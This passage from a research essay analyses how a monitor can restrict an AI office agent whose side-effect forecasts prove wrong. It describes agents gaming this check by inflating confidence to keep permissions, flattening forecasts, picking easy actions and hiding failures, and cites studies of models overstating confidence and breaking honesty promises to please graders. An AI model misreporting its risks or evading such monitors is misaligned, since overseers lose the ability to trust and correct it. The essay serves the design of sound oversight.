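| Ganguly and colleagues' method | The same error bars and smooth behaviour | The limit on total violations no longer applies |

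An ensemble can also be confidently wrong. If none of its models was trained on a sheet that sends emails, all of them will predict no email, and their agreement will look like certainty.

A result outside the error bars shows that a safety proof no longer applies, which gives the agent a clear reason to restrict itself. The monitor could respond by increasing β, which widens the error bars. The agent would then automatically lose the doubtful actions, because they would no longer pass the check. CRABS doesn't do this, but Luo and Ma point out that wider error bars make the certified region smaller. However, a few surprises could leave the agent unable to act, as happened to the robot whose safety areas around pedestrians kept growing.

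### Misses as training data

The monitor already records every edit and whether it led to a miss. If it also stored information available before each edit, such as the type of sheet, whether other sheets refer to it and whether it has automatic rules, the record could be used to train a classifier that estimates the chance of a miss. The monitor could then block any edit whose estimated chance is too high. The classifier could also assess edits to linked sheets that the agent has never edited before.

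Suppose the office agent has made 200 edits, of which 160 were to plain records and brought one miss, and 40 were to linked records and brought nine. If the pattern continues, and a person needs three minutes to review a draft, the next 200 edits would turn out as follows:

| Rule | Direct edits | Drafts | Expected misses | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 200 | 0 | 10 | None |
| Ban on all edits | 0 | 200 | 0 | 10 hours |
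| Ban on edits to linked records | 160 | 40 | 1 | 2 hours |

The learned ban prevents nine of the ten expected misses for a fifth of the review time.

Learning a narrow ban too early is risky. After three misses, all on linked records, the classifier might select some other feature that the three sheets share by chance. With 50 irrelevant features to test, each of which applies to a fifth of the edits, there is about a 33% chance that at least one fits all three misses. The monitor should begin with a ban on all edits and narrow it as evidence accumulates. One miss in 160 plain edits puts the true miss rate for plain edits below about 3%, with 95% confidence. The monitor can narrow the ban sooner if the owner has named "linked" as a likely cause in advance.

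Whether the agent was at fault matters less for deciding which actions it should give up than for scoring its forecasts. If a sheet's effect contract omitted an email that an edit would send, the agent's failure to predict the email should not count against it, but edits to that sheet are still risky until someone corrects the contract.

A miss can also be harmless, so the classifier might block edits that do no harm. As with the automatic update of λ, the owner needs a separate limit on harm, which here requires its own labels.

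### Training the agent on the effects of its tools

An owner could train the agent to understand its tools better instead of blocking actions from outside. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes a simulated office in which every tool's definition lists the kind of change it makes and the records it reads and writes. A program replays the agent's calls, and the agent fails a task if anything outside the task's goal has changed. Training on correct examples raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task. On a harder set with new kinds of task and distracting extra tools, it rose from 52% to 81%.

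Caution carried over poorly to new tools. In 498 office tasks, the model made 94 destructive calls without asking before training and none afterwards. In 547 tasks in an online shop, with tools it had never seen, it made 7 such calls before training and between 24 and 37 afterwards. The model had apparently tied the habit of asking to the names of the office tools. Adding the effects to the tool descriptions and renaming some tools during training only reduced the number from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

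The experiments also used about 7,600 examples of wrong actions, each paired with the right one. Three ways of training against the wrong actions did no better on the harder set than further training on good examples, and success in the shop was 12 to 21 percentage points lower. One class of examples discouraged handling items one at a time when a single call would do. With one of the three methods, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%.

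The result comes from artificial mistakes and a small model, so it may not hold for real misses. It still suggests that misses are more useful for training the monitor's classifier than for teaching an agent what to avoid. If the owner trains the agent on them, each miss should probably become a positive example that pairs the same edit with a correct list of its effects.

### When the learned limit is wrong

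The main objection to a learned limit is that it is another forecast. The agent lost its permission because it misjudged what its edits would do, and a classifier must then predict which edits are dangerous. If nothing in the data distinguishes sheets that send emails from those that don't, the classifier will fail on the same edits as the agent.

One reply is to allow an edit only if even a pessimistic estimate of its risk, given the classifier's uncertainty, is acceptable. With a 5% risk limit and 95% confidence, a new type of sheet would need 59 clean edits in a row before the agent could edit it. A person could make those edits while the agent forecasts their effects. As Zhang and colleagues note, existing methods of this kind reduce the risk of violations but still need data from live exploration. Their uncertainty estimates can also be wrong, especially for sheets unlike any in the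 data.

Another approach is to permit only what someone has safely demonstrated, as CoCoRL does, and have the agent write drafts for everything else. This involves much less guessing, but it limits what the agent can do and still depends on describing the edits in the right terms.

The most practical answer is probably to test the classifier the same way as the agent. Its estimates are probabilities, so the monitor can bet against them using the test described earlier. If permitted edits lead to more misses than the classifier predicted, the monitor restores the ban on all edits, which requires no forecast. This method still allows a few misses before the alarm, so it suits edits better than deletions.

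The test can't detect a limit that is too strict, because blocked edits produce no misses whether or not they are dangerous. To find such limits, the monitor needs the same kinds of evidence that let a restricted agent regain a permission, such as trials in a test copy or edits that a person makes.

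## Would an agent that wants to keep its permissions forecast honestly?

Every trigger described so far relies on the agent's forecasts being its best guesses. But once permissions depend on those forecasts, a false one may benefit the agent more than an accurate one. Training that rewards finished tasks also rewards whatever lets the agent finish them, which may include understating a risk, so the agent doesn't need anything like a human wish for freedom to do so. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, which analyses approval by stated confidence, likewise uses its agent to model the pressure from training, not what the agent thinks.

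### Why a reward for autonomy breaks a proper score

An agent that cares only about its Brier score does best by stating the truth, as an earlier example showed. To see why this holds in general, let p be the true chance that an edit brings no undeclared change, and r the chance that the agent states. The expected score is

(r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

The forecast has no effect on p × (1 − p), and (r − p)² is zero only when r = p.

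*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* adds a reward for acting without asking. Leaving out the part that the forecast can't change, the agent's payoff is

−w_C × (r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R

Here q(r) is the chance of approval at stated confidence r, R is the reward for the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy.

Suppose the office agent may edit without asking only if it states at least a 98% chance of no undeclared change. For one edit, it knows that the true chance is 90%. If it says so, it gets no approval and a payoff of 0. If it says 98%, it loses 0.08² = 0.0064 times w_C and gains w_A × R. With a task reward of 1, inflating pays whenever w_A is more than 0.0064 of w_C. In general, it pays when

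w_A × R > w_C × (threshold − p)²

Training would have to weight calibration at least 156 times as heavily as autonomy to keep the agent's forecast for this edit honest. For an edit with a true chance of 97%, the factor is 10,000. However large the weight, the agent will still gain by inflating its forecasts for some edits just below the threshold.

A gradual approval rule also causes inflation. If the autonomy weight is small, the agent overstates its confidence by about

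(w_A × R / 2w_C) × q′(p)

where q′(p) is how steeply the chance of approval rises around the honest forecast. If w_A is 1% of w_C, R is 1 and each extra percentage point of confidence adds two points to the chance of approval, the agent overstates its confidence by about one point.

An owner who knows the weights can correct for this by raising the threshold by the square root of w_A × R / w_C. If that ratio is 0.0064, the correction is 0.08, so a threshold of 98% lets through exactly the edits with a true chance of at least 90%. But an owner who needs a true chance of at least 98% would have to set the threshold at 106%, which no forecast can reach. The correction works for a 98% requirement only if the ratio is at most 0.0004. It also assumes that every task has the same reward.

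Inflation does leave traces. The paper's bound for telling a stated rate from a true one that differs by Δ, with 5% error rates in both directions, is

2 × ln(1/0.05) / Δ²

For Δ = 0.08, about 940 observations are enough. The betting test described earlier would take 36 to 55 edits on average to detect the same gap, between a stated risk of 2% and a true risk of 10%. The bound needs more because it has to cover every level of confidence, while chance variation is small when misses are rare. Both figures apply only if the monitor analyzes the inflated forecasts separately from the honest ones.

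### The trilemma

The theorem shows that no agent can be helpful, calibrated, and fully autonomous at once. A helpful agent chooses the most useful action for every task, a calibrated agent states its true chance of success, and a fully autonomous agent gets approval every time. The theorem assumes that the agent knows the true chance, that the owner sees only the stated one, and that for some tasks the most useful action's chance of success is below the approval threshold.

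The proof uses a task whose most useful action has a true chance below the threshold. A fully helpful agent must choose that action, and a calibrated agent must state its true chance. Because the stated chance is then below the threshold, the agent doesn't reliably get approval and can't be fully autonomous.

With a strict threshold, an agent that is unsure about its most useful action must give up some autonomy, honesty or usefulness. It can admit its doubt and ask for permission, inflate its confidence and act alone, or choose a less useful action that it is sure about, if one exists, such as changing one field of the order sheet instead of three.

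The theorem is less alarming than its name suggests, because few owners want full autonomy, which includes approval of the actions the threshold is meant to stop. An agent can still forecast honestly and act usefully as long as someone else handles the doubtful tasks. The practical problem is the inflation, because an agent that gains from autonomy won't choose that combination on its own.

### Whether language models respond to these incentives

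The researchers tested the mechanism by selecting answers instead of training a model. The small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, 32 times with each of five random seeds. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave to its own words, because its stated confidence was useless. In an earlier run, 93% of the selected answers came with a claim of 100% confidence.

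A program then picked the answer with the best payoff from up to 32 candidates. It calculated each payoff by scoring the answer's confidence against whether the answer was right, then adding a bonus if the confidence was above a threshold. There were 540 configurations, which combined six candidate counts, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and five seeds.

Without a bonus, choosing among 32 answers improved the average Brier score by 50% over taking a single answer. With the largest bonus, the score was 41% worse than with none. When the threshold was 0.7, 65.8% of the program's choices on hard questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% of single answers. The results held for two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B.

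This result is better evidence for the arithmetic than for how agents behave, because the program applied the payoff directly and no model chose to exaggerate. Inflation was also much greater on hard questions than easy ones, but that difference appeared even when the program picked answers at random, so it probably comes from ordinary overconfidence.

In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models choose what confidence to report. Six agents worked on the same problem, and the two that stated the highest confidence were selected. When selection brought a reward, the agents' stated confidence averaged 0.218 higher than when the researchers only asked again, and 95.8% of the eligible agents moved above the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the average rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. This fits the formula, since an agent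 close to the cutoff needs to exaggerate only slightly.

In *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), a language model earned a fee for every task a user gave it, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, so ignorance couldn't explain a false report. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

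In both experiments, the model knew about the reward when it answered. The best evidence on the separate question of whether training by itself makes models pursue approval comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They studied intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that rewarded capability and included no safety training. Approval-seeking is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader, the program that scores its work, behaves just like one that does what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

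The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
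|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a 16-percentage-point difference early in training and a 78-point difference later. On harmless choices of programming style, the models also became more likely, on average, to side with the grader over the run. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and the results may not hold for released models, which do get safety training.

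Their definition of a grader includes a monitor that checks a model in deployment, so the finding applies directly to the self-restriction rule. The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a well-designed score might produce honest forecasts from such a model. But that honesty would depend on the score, and could disappear wherever the agent believes nobody is checking.

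### When permissions depend on a record

The trilemma concerns one decision at a time, but under the self-restriction rule, an agent that understates risks now may lose its permission later, which should deter it somewhat.

Arghal and colleagues analyse a two-round game in which a user decides each round whether to give the agent a task. They prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium. If the user assumes that every report is honest, she attributes a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so a false report doesn't damage the agent's reputation. A monitor avoids this problem if it counts every miss against the stated probability without assuming honesty. But they also show that an agent always inflates its reported confidence if it cares little enough about the next round, and this result probably still applies.

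Losing the permission deters the agent from understating risk if it loses more approvals than it gained. Suppose a fifth of the office agent's edits carry a 10% risk of a miss, and honest forecasts would get only the other four fifths approved. If the agent claims a 2% risk for the dangerous edits, it gets about 50 more of them approved before the betting test on those edits raises the alarm. It then loses the permission for about 80 edits, as in the earlier schedule. Honest forecasts would have got 64 of those approved, so understating the risk leaves the agent with about 14 fewer approvals overall.

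If the agent could regain its permission after 40 edits, it would lose only 32 approvals, and it would gain more than it lost by inflating its forecasts. The restriction has to last longer when detection is slower. The threat of restriction also fails when the agent has no future approvals to lose, either because all its edits are risky and honest forecasts would never get them approved, or because it is about to finish its last task.

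A record without a gate pushes forecasts the other way, towards the exaggerated risks mentioned earlier. A gate counteracts this by blocking edits with a high stated risk. This is another reason to use both, although the two pressures won't cancel out exactly.

### Long lists and flat forecasts

A change the agent declared doesn't count as a miss, so the agent has a reason to declare every change it can imagine. Tool makers have the same incentive under Wei and Xiong's effect contracts, which may list effects that never occur.

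The monitor can discourage an agent from overstating the chance of side effects by asking for a probability for each declared change and scoring them all. Suppose an edit has 50 possible side effects, each with a 2% chance. Honest forecasts have a total expected Brier score of 50 × 0.0196 = 0.98, while stating 50% for each one gives 50 × 0.25 = 12.5, and lower scores are better. This works only for specific entries. "Other sheets may change" covers almost anything, so an agent could honestly give it a high probability. The owner can require fixed categories, such as messages, deletions and changes to access rights, but then has to choose the right ones in advance.

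The agent could also forecast the same risk for every edit. Suppose four fifths of its edits carry no risk and one fifth carry a 10% risk. If it forecasts 2% every time, its record looks perfectly calibrated, and the gate approves everything. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* acknowledges that its impossibility result can fail if calibration only has to hold on average.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under all earlier calibration measures, a forecaster who always states the average rate gets an error at least as low as an honest one. For example, if an honest agent gives ten edits ten different probabilities, each probability is compared with only one outcome, so every comparison shows a gap.

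The paper proposes a measure under which honest forecasts score best, but an agent that wants to keep its permissions has more at stake than its score. The Brier score penalises a flat 2% forecast only slightly, with an average of 0.0196 against 0.0180 for honest forecasts. Keeping a separate record for risky edits is more effective, because a 10% miss rate against a 2% forecast soon triggers the alarm, but the owner has to know which edits belong in that record.

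### Easy actions

An agent can improve its record by choosing actions with predictable results. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example in which an expert recommends an action, predicts its outcome, and receives a reward based on a version of the Brier score where higher is better. The best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. An honest forecast scores 1/m for the best action and 1 for the bad action, so the expert recommends the bad action.

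They prove that this problem is general. A scoring rule that encourages good recommendations can strictly reward the expert for correctly predicting only the expected value of the recommended action's results to the decision maker, and nothing else about those results. They propose giving or selling the expert a share in the project, so the expert gains when the decision turns out well. For the office agent, this would mean a reward based on the usefulness of its work minus any damage. That reward can't also ensure an honest forecast for each side effect, which the monitor needs.

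A simpler measure is to have someone other than the agent assign the tasks and to keep separate records for each class, as before. Some edits are still easier than others, and the agent can decline the hard ones. The monitor can record how often the agent declines, but declining is sometimes the right decision.

The betting test also gives an agent more credit for exaggerating the risk of easy edits. Suppose each edit has a 0.1% chance of a miss and the monitor bets on a rate five times the forecast. Twenty clean edits reduce the evidence against the agent by 8% if it forecasts 0.1%, but by 82% if it forecasts 2%. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024) notes a related weakness in one common measure of error, which a forecaster can lower by basing new forecasts on its past record.

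The second test suggested earlier, for pessimistic forecasts, would discourage this, but it would need about 157 clean edits in a row to tell a 2% risk from a 0.1% risk. Regularly resetting the evidence at least limits how much credit an agent can build up.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

In the game that Arghal and colleagues study, the user sees how well the agent performs only if she gives it the task. An agent that expects to fail can gain by stating low confidence, because the user then does the work herself and never sees the agent fail. They show that this happens only if the user believes that most agents are dishonest.

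In an office, an agent should hand over an edit that it expects to go wrong. But its record then covers only the edits it was confident about, which makes it look more capable than it is. An agent also gains if the actions it is unsure about affect software that the monitor can't inspect.

Zhou and colleagues counter this with random audits. The auditor checks every candidate, including those that weren't selected, with a fixed probability and divides each result by that probability. With a 5% audit rate, each audited result counts 20 times. The average stays right, but it gets noisier as audits become rarer. The audit rate mustn't depend on what the agent reports.

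Auditing an edit that nobody made is harder. Someone could run it in a test copy, but the copy may lack the hidden rules that cause side effects. They could also make the edit for real, but not if it is a deletion.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Proper scores assume that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. A side-effect forecast violates this assumption if a reviewer reads it and then checks the sheet more carefully.

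Suppose a reviewer takes more care when the agent states a higher risk, so that the chance of a miss is 20% minus half the stated probability. If the agent states 13.3%, the chance is also 13.3%, so the forecast is accurate and the expected Brier score is 0.116. If the agent states 22.5%, the chance falls to 8.75% and the expected score improves to 0.099. This is the best-scoring forecast, and it is more than twice the true risk.

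This exaggeration happens to prevent misses, but the same incentive can cause harm. When the agent forecasts honestly, its expected score is p × (1 − p), which is lowest when the outcome is certain. A side effect that is sure to happen scores as well as one that is sure not to. An agent that can influence the outcome therefore has a reason to make it predictable, whether or not the outcome is good. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that proper scores can reward this kind of manipulation and describes a simple class of scoring rules that avoids it in a model with audits.

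*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that a suitable scoring rule can bring yes-or-no forecasts as close as desired to accurate ones, if the forecast has only limited influence on the outcome. It also proves that this is impossible with more than two possible outcomes. That is a reason to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each side effect. A monitor could also keep forecasts hidden until the edit is finished, but then the reviewer couldn't use them.

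Another option is to ask the agent for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a miss if the reviewer checks the sheet and the chance if nobody does. The monitor can then compare the outcome only with the forecast whose condition was met, so an error in the other forecast stays hidden.

### Scoring forecasts for actions that nobody takes

The same difficulty arises whenever forecasts determine which action someone takes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind 2/5. An expert who is paid for improving the forecast believes the right figures are 1/3 and 2/5. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, where the forecast was already right, and the expert earns nothing. If the expert claims wind has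 no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule makes honesty strictly best if the decision maker always picks the action that looks best. Chen and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can do so if every action has some chance of being chosen and the score is divided by the chosen action's probability. An action chosen 1% of the time would have its score multiplied by 100.

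For the office agent, the monitor would occasionally let through an edit that it would normally block. An owner might accept this for edits to a sheet, but not for deletions. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that making the probability of such exceptions very small makes rewards erratic and still leaves a chance of large losses. It suggests scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. The result of a run in a test copy could serve as the proxy, though the copy might behave differently from the original.

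*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids random choices by having at least two forecasters compete, so that one's gain is the other's loss. In equilibrium, the decision maker can always choose the best action. But if both forecasters are copies of the same model, they may overlook the same email rule, and neither would gain by pointing it out.

All of these methods assume that the forecaster's only interest in the decision is its score, which is false for an agent that gains from approval.

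### Removing the agent's stake

One approach is to compensate for that interest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) presents scoring rules for experts who care which decision results from their forecast. Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to language models by subtracting the value of being selected from the agent's reward, so that only accuracy counts. They also gave the agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report. With an ordinary Brier score, agents using this tool crossed the cutoff 75.3% of the time. With compensation, the rate fell to 2.1%, and adding a penalty for displacing other agents lowered it to 0.8%.

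The agents might have done worse without the tool. The compensation also has to match the benefit exactly. If it falls short by 0.01 and the Brier score has a weight of 1, an agent just below the threshold can still gain by exaggerating its forecast by up to 10 percentage points, because 0.1² = 0.01. Compensation makes most sense during training, where developers control the reward.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* proposes two other remedies. Both give up full autonomy to keep useful actions and honest forecasts.

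With commitment, the owner decides in advance which tasks the agent may do alone, and a capable person or system does the rest. The office agent could edit approved sheets and pass on everything else, along with any edit to an approved sheet whose honest forecast falls below the threshold. But the paper assumes that something forces the agent to follow this policy and report honestly. Commitment limits inflated forecasts to edits on approved sheets, but the agent would still gain by overstating its confidence in a doubtful one.

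Role separation assigns the forecast to a critic, which could be a separate model, instead of the agent seeking approval to act. The critic estimates the chance of an undeclared change and is rewarded only for accuracy. It gains nothing from approval, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The monitor would restrict the acting agent when the critic's forecasts prove wrong. This makes sense because nobody can reliably foresee what that agent's edits will do.

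The critic needs as much information about the planned edit as the agent has. Its small errors also matter more than they appear to from its Brier score. A small error barely changes the score, because the penalty grows with the square of the error, but the share of risky edits that the critic wrongly approves grows roughly in proportion to the error. A critic with a nearly perfect score could therefore still approve many risky edits close to the threshold.

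Role separation is probably the better choice for an office agent, since it removes the incentive to forecast dishonestly instead of trying to outweigh it. Training must not reward the critic when the acting agent finishes a task, or the same incentive would return.

An owner can also estimate how much an agent inflates its forecasts by asking for some when nothing depends on them, as Zhou and colleagues did, and comparing these with forecasts that decide an approval. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one would not be fully reassuring, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise such comparisons as tests and answer accordingly.

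## When does the restriction fail to trigger without any gaming?

An agent can forecast honestly, do real damage and still keep its permissions. The trigger reacts only to certain patterns in the record of wrong forecasts, and some failures don't produce those patterns.

### Slow decline

TRAP, the policy that cuts authority after a sharp fall in readiness, is an example. In Shihab and colleagues' 100 simulated traces, readiness fell by about 0.31 in a single step. They spread the same fall over 5, 10 or 20 steps, then counted how many of the 20 steps in the bad period the agent spent at a higher authority level than its readiness score justified.

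| Decline spread over | Traces in which TRAP cut authority | Steps with too much authority: TRAP | Symmetric rule | No changes at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 100 | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| 5 steps | 4 | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| 10 steps | 0 | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| 20 steps | 0 | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

When the decline was gradual, TRAP did no better than a policy that never changes anything. It lowers the agent's level only if the score falls by more than 0.10 in one step. With the decline spread over ten steps, the largest one-step drop in any trace was 0.094, so the agent kept its level however low the score went. The symmetric rule compares the score with a fixed boundary, so it nearly always cut authority eventually, although the slowest decline delayed the cut from 2 steps to about 9.

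TRAP also looked very stable during the slow declines because its authority hardly ever changed, so an owner who checked only for stability would have seen nothing wrong.

Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger that looks at the level of the score, but they haven't tested it. The betting test described earlier avoids TRAP's mistake because it adds up evidence over many edits. Its weakness is the credit that an agent builds up during a long clean record. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, removes that credit. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the standard formula:

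S(i) = max(0, S(i − 1) + Z(i))

Z(i) is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for the latest observation, and the alarm goes off when S reaches a chosen level h. For the office agent, a miss adds ln 5, or about 1.61, and a clean edit subtracts about 0.085. The sum can't fall below zero, so clean edits can't build up a surplus that offsets later misses. With h = ln 1,000, or about 6.9, a well-calibrated agent makes at least 1,000 edits on average before a false alarm. Five misses in a row always set off the alarm, whereas the betting test needed thirteen after 200 clean edits. If the true miss rate rises to 10%, the alarm goes off after about 80 edits on average.

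A cumulative test still needs a baseline for normal behaviour. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a CUSUM rule developed on one language model and applied unchanged to two others. It caught only 6 of 18 deteriorating dialogues with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 stable dialogues. In the self-restriction rule, the agent's forecasts serve as the baseline.

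Some drift is hard to detect at any speed. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the velocity readings of simulated walking robots and watched for a rise in the errors of a model that predicted their next state. Detectors almost never caught drift below a certain rate and almost always caught drift slightly above it. When the corruption swung back and forth around zero, no detector caught it at any strength. An office agent could fail to detect similar drift in its own forecasts. If 8% of its edits miss in the last week of each month and none miss in the other three, its average over four weeks with the same number of edits is the 2% it forecasts.

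The robots could also fail before the alarm. At one drift rate, a one-legged robot called Hopper fell after 25 steps on average, while the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. (Hopper was unstable to begin with, and fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift.)

### Rare disasters

Suppose the office agent has permission to delete records and has made 300 deletions without a miss. If each deletion has a chance p of going wrong, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

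p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. An agent that makes 100 deletions a week could then destroy about one record a week. It would take about 3,000 clean deletions to bring that upper limit down to 0.1%, and about 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%.

Even this assumes that the deletions are independent and resemble future ones. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) warns that repeated attempts at one task can't simply be counted as independent trials, and that a reported failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of trials.

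A trigger that reacts to misses cannot prevent the first irreversible one, because it has no miss to react to until then. If each deletion has a 0.1% chance of destroying the only copy of a record, the chance of at least one loss in 1,000 deletions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A faster test would only shorten the time between the first loss and the restriction.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a general version of this for an irreversible event that happens in an instant and whose probability depends only on which actions the agent has available. Removing the dangerous action can lower that probability, but monitoring can't. The proof assumes there are no warning signs. If smaller misses tend to come before a disaster, suspending deletions after wrong forecasts about edits, as suggested earlier, still helps. So does a delay before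 deletions become permanent. If deleted records stay in a bin for 30 days, someone has time to notice the mistake and restore them.

Asking for help can also prevent harm. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, in general, a learning algorithm is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe unless it constantly asks a mentor for help. However, if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a family that standard methods can learn, the agent can ask less and less often while its results approach the mentor's. This is an argument for requiring approval for deletions from the first day instead of after the first wrong forecast.

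A limit on average harm is also poor protection, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. An agent that destroys one archive in 1,000 actions is still well within a 5% target. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which can't compensate for a crash by driving superbly later.

An average can also hide a whole class of failures. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman et al., 2026) shows that if the overall limit is α, a class that makes up a share p of the total can fail at a rate of α/p. If deletions are 5% of the office agent's actions, a 5% overall limit allows every deletion to go wrong. In the paper's example, a test with hidden text meant to redirect agents' tool calls, the overall violation rate was 2.9%, far below the 10% limit, yet every attacked field that set a recipient or destination got through.

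They recommend a separate limit for each kind of field, but rare kinds may have too few examples. Their method needs at least 99 examples to certify a 1% limit, and they had at most 22 for credentials such as passwords.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes limiting the total estimated loss instead of the average. Before each irreversible effect, the system subtracts the effect's estimated loss from a budget shared by all of an owner's agents, and it refuses the action if the budget would run out. In a controlled study, checking one effect at a time let groups of agents exceed the owner's risk limit by up to 48 times. The shared budget kept every run within the limit as long as the loss estimates were right, but how to set those estimates is still an unsolved problem.

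### Effects that nobody records

The trigger can count only the side effects that the monitor records. If the monitor catches one in five, an agent that forecasts a 2% chance of side effects but causes them 10% of the time looks perfectly calibrated.

*From Trace to Fix* (2026) describes an agent that had to recover six missing records from a database. It began with an ordinary read, which succeeded with no reported error but deleted the log file that held the only copy of the records. The agent tried to back up the log afterwards, then repeatedly rebuilt and destroyed it with the same kind of read until time ran out. A monitor that compares only database tables would probably have missed this, because the log was a separate file. Reading also looks like the safest permission an agent can have.

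Other effects appear too late for the monitor to catch. A changed delivery date might cause the software to send a wrong invoice a month later, after the monitor has counted the edit as clean. The monitor could keep each result open for a month, but the trigger would then react a month late.

The agent's own view of events is even less complete. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) traces 51 effects of security flaws in the software around agents. In 15 cases, evidence of the effect entered the tool's output path but disappeared before reaching the model. In another 4, it never entered the tool's output. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that restoring an agent from a saved state can also erase its record of something an outside service has already done. The monitor should therefore store its log somewhere a restore doesn't affect.

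The hardest changes to record are changes to what people know or believe. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call such a change an epistemic side effect when the task did not specify it. An agent can create a false belief, leave someone ignorant of something they used to know, or reveal something true that leads to harm.

Suppose a warehouse manager printed the order sheet yesterday, and the office agent moves a delivery date today. The database shows exactly the changes the agent declared, so the monitor records no miss. But the manager's sheet still has the old date, so the manager may send the truck on the wrong day.

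Klassen and colleagues tested a remedy in a simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, and then a person who can't see inside closed cupboards comes in. An ordinary robot put all the dishes and utensils in one cupboard because that was quickest, so the person looked for the dishes in the wrong place. In another test, the robot took the shortest path and knocked over a "wet floor" sign, and the person slipped. They then gave the robot an extra reward based on how well the person could do afterwards, given what the person had observed. With this reward, the robot put everything back where it had found it and went around the sign.

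The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, which would be much harder to do for a real office. In a talk also titled *Epistemic Side Effects*, McIlraith (2023) argues that changes to beliefs are harder to predict and detect than physical ones. A monitor could still record a rough substitute for beliefs, such as who opened or printed the sheet before the date changed, and the agent could forecast which of those people need to know.

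### The wrong measure of error

A monitor with a complete record can still score the wrong forecasts. Suppose the office agent must either delete or archive a record. Deleting it saves €5 of work, but losing the only copy would cost €20,000. The agent also forecasts whether its edits will change the width of a column, which nobody cares about.

| Side effect | True chance | Forecast | Squared error | Effect on the decision |
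|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion destroys the only copy | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0000008 | Reverses it |
| Edit changes a column's width | 60% | 5% | 0.30 | None |

The agent forecasts an expected loss of €2 from deleting, so deleting looks €3 better than archiving. The true expected loss is €20, which makes deleting €15 worse. This error reverses the decision but barely affects an average score, because the harmless error on edits dominates the average. A trigger based on that average would therefore restrict edits but not deletions. A betting test run only on deletions, with the true rate of 0.1% as its rival rate, would need at least two lost records before it raised an alarm.

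Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dual-Frontier* that, when an agent plans with a learned model of the world, a small model error can reverse the ranking of two actions and a large one can leave the value of every plan correct. In their first construction, one action succeeds 50% of the time. If another succeeds 49% of the time and the model predicts 51%, an error of two percentage points reverses the ranking, and any smaller error can do the same. In their second, the model's error is as large as possible because it is always wrong about one detail, but that detail doesn't affect the reward, so the model still gives every plan its correct value. The reversal in the first construction does little harm because the two actions are nearly tied, but a small error is much more harmful when one of the outcomes is a disaster.

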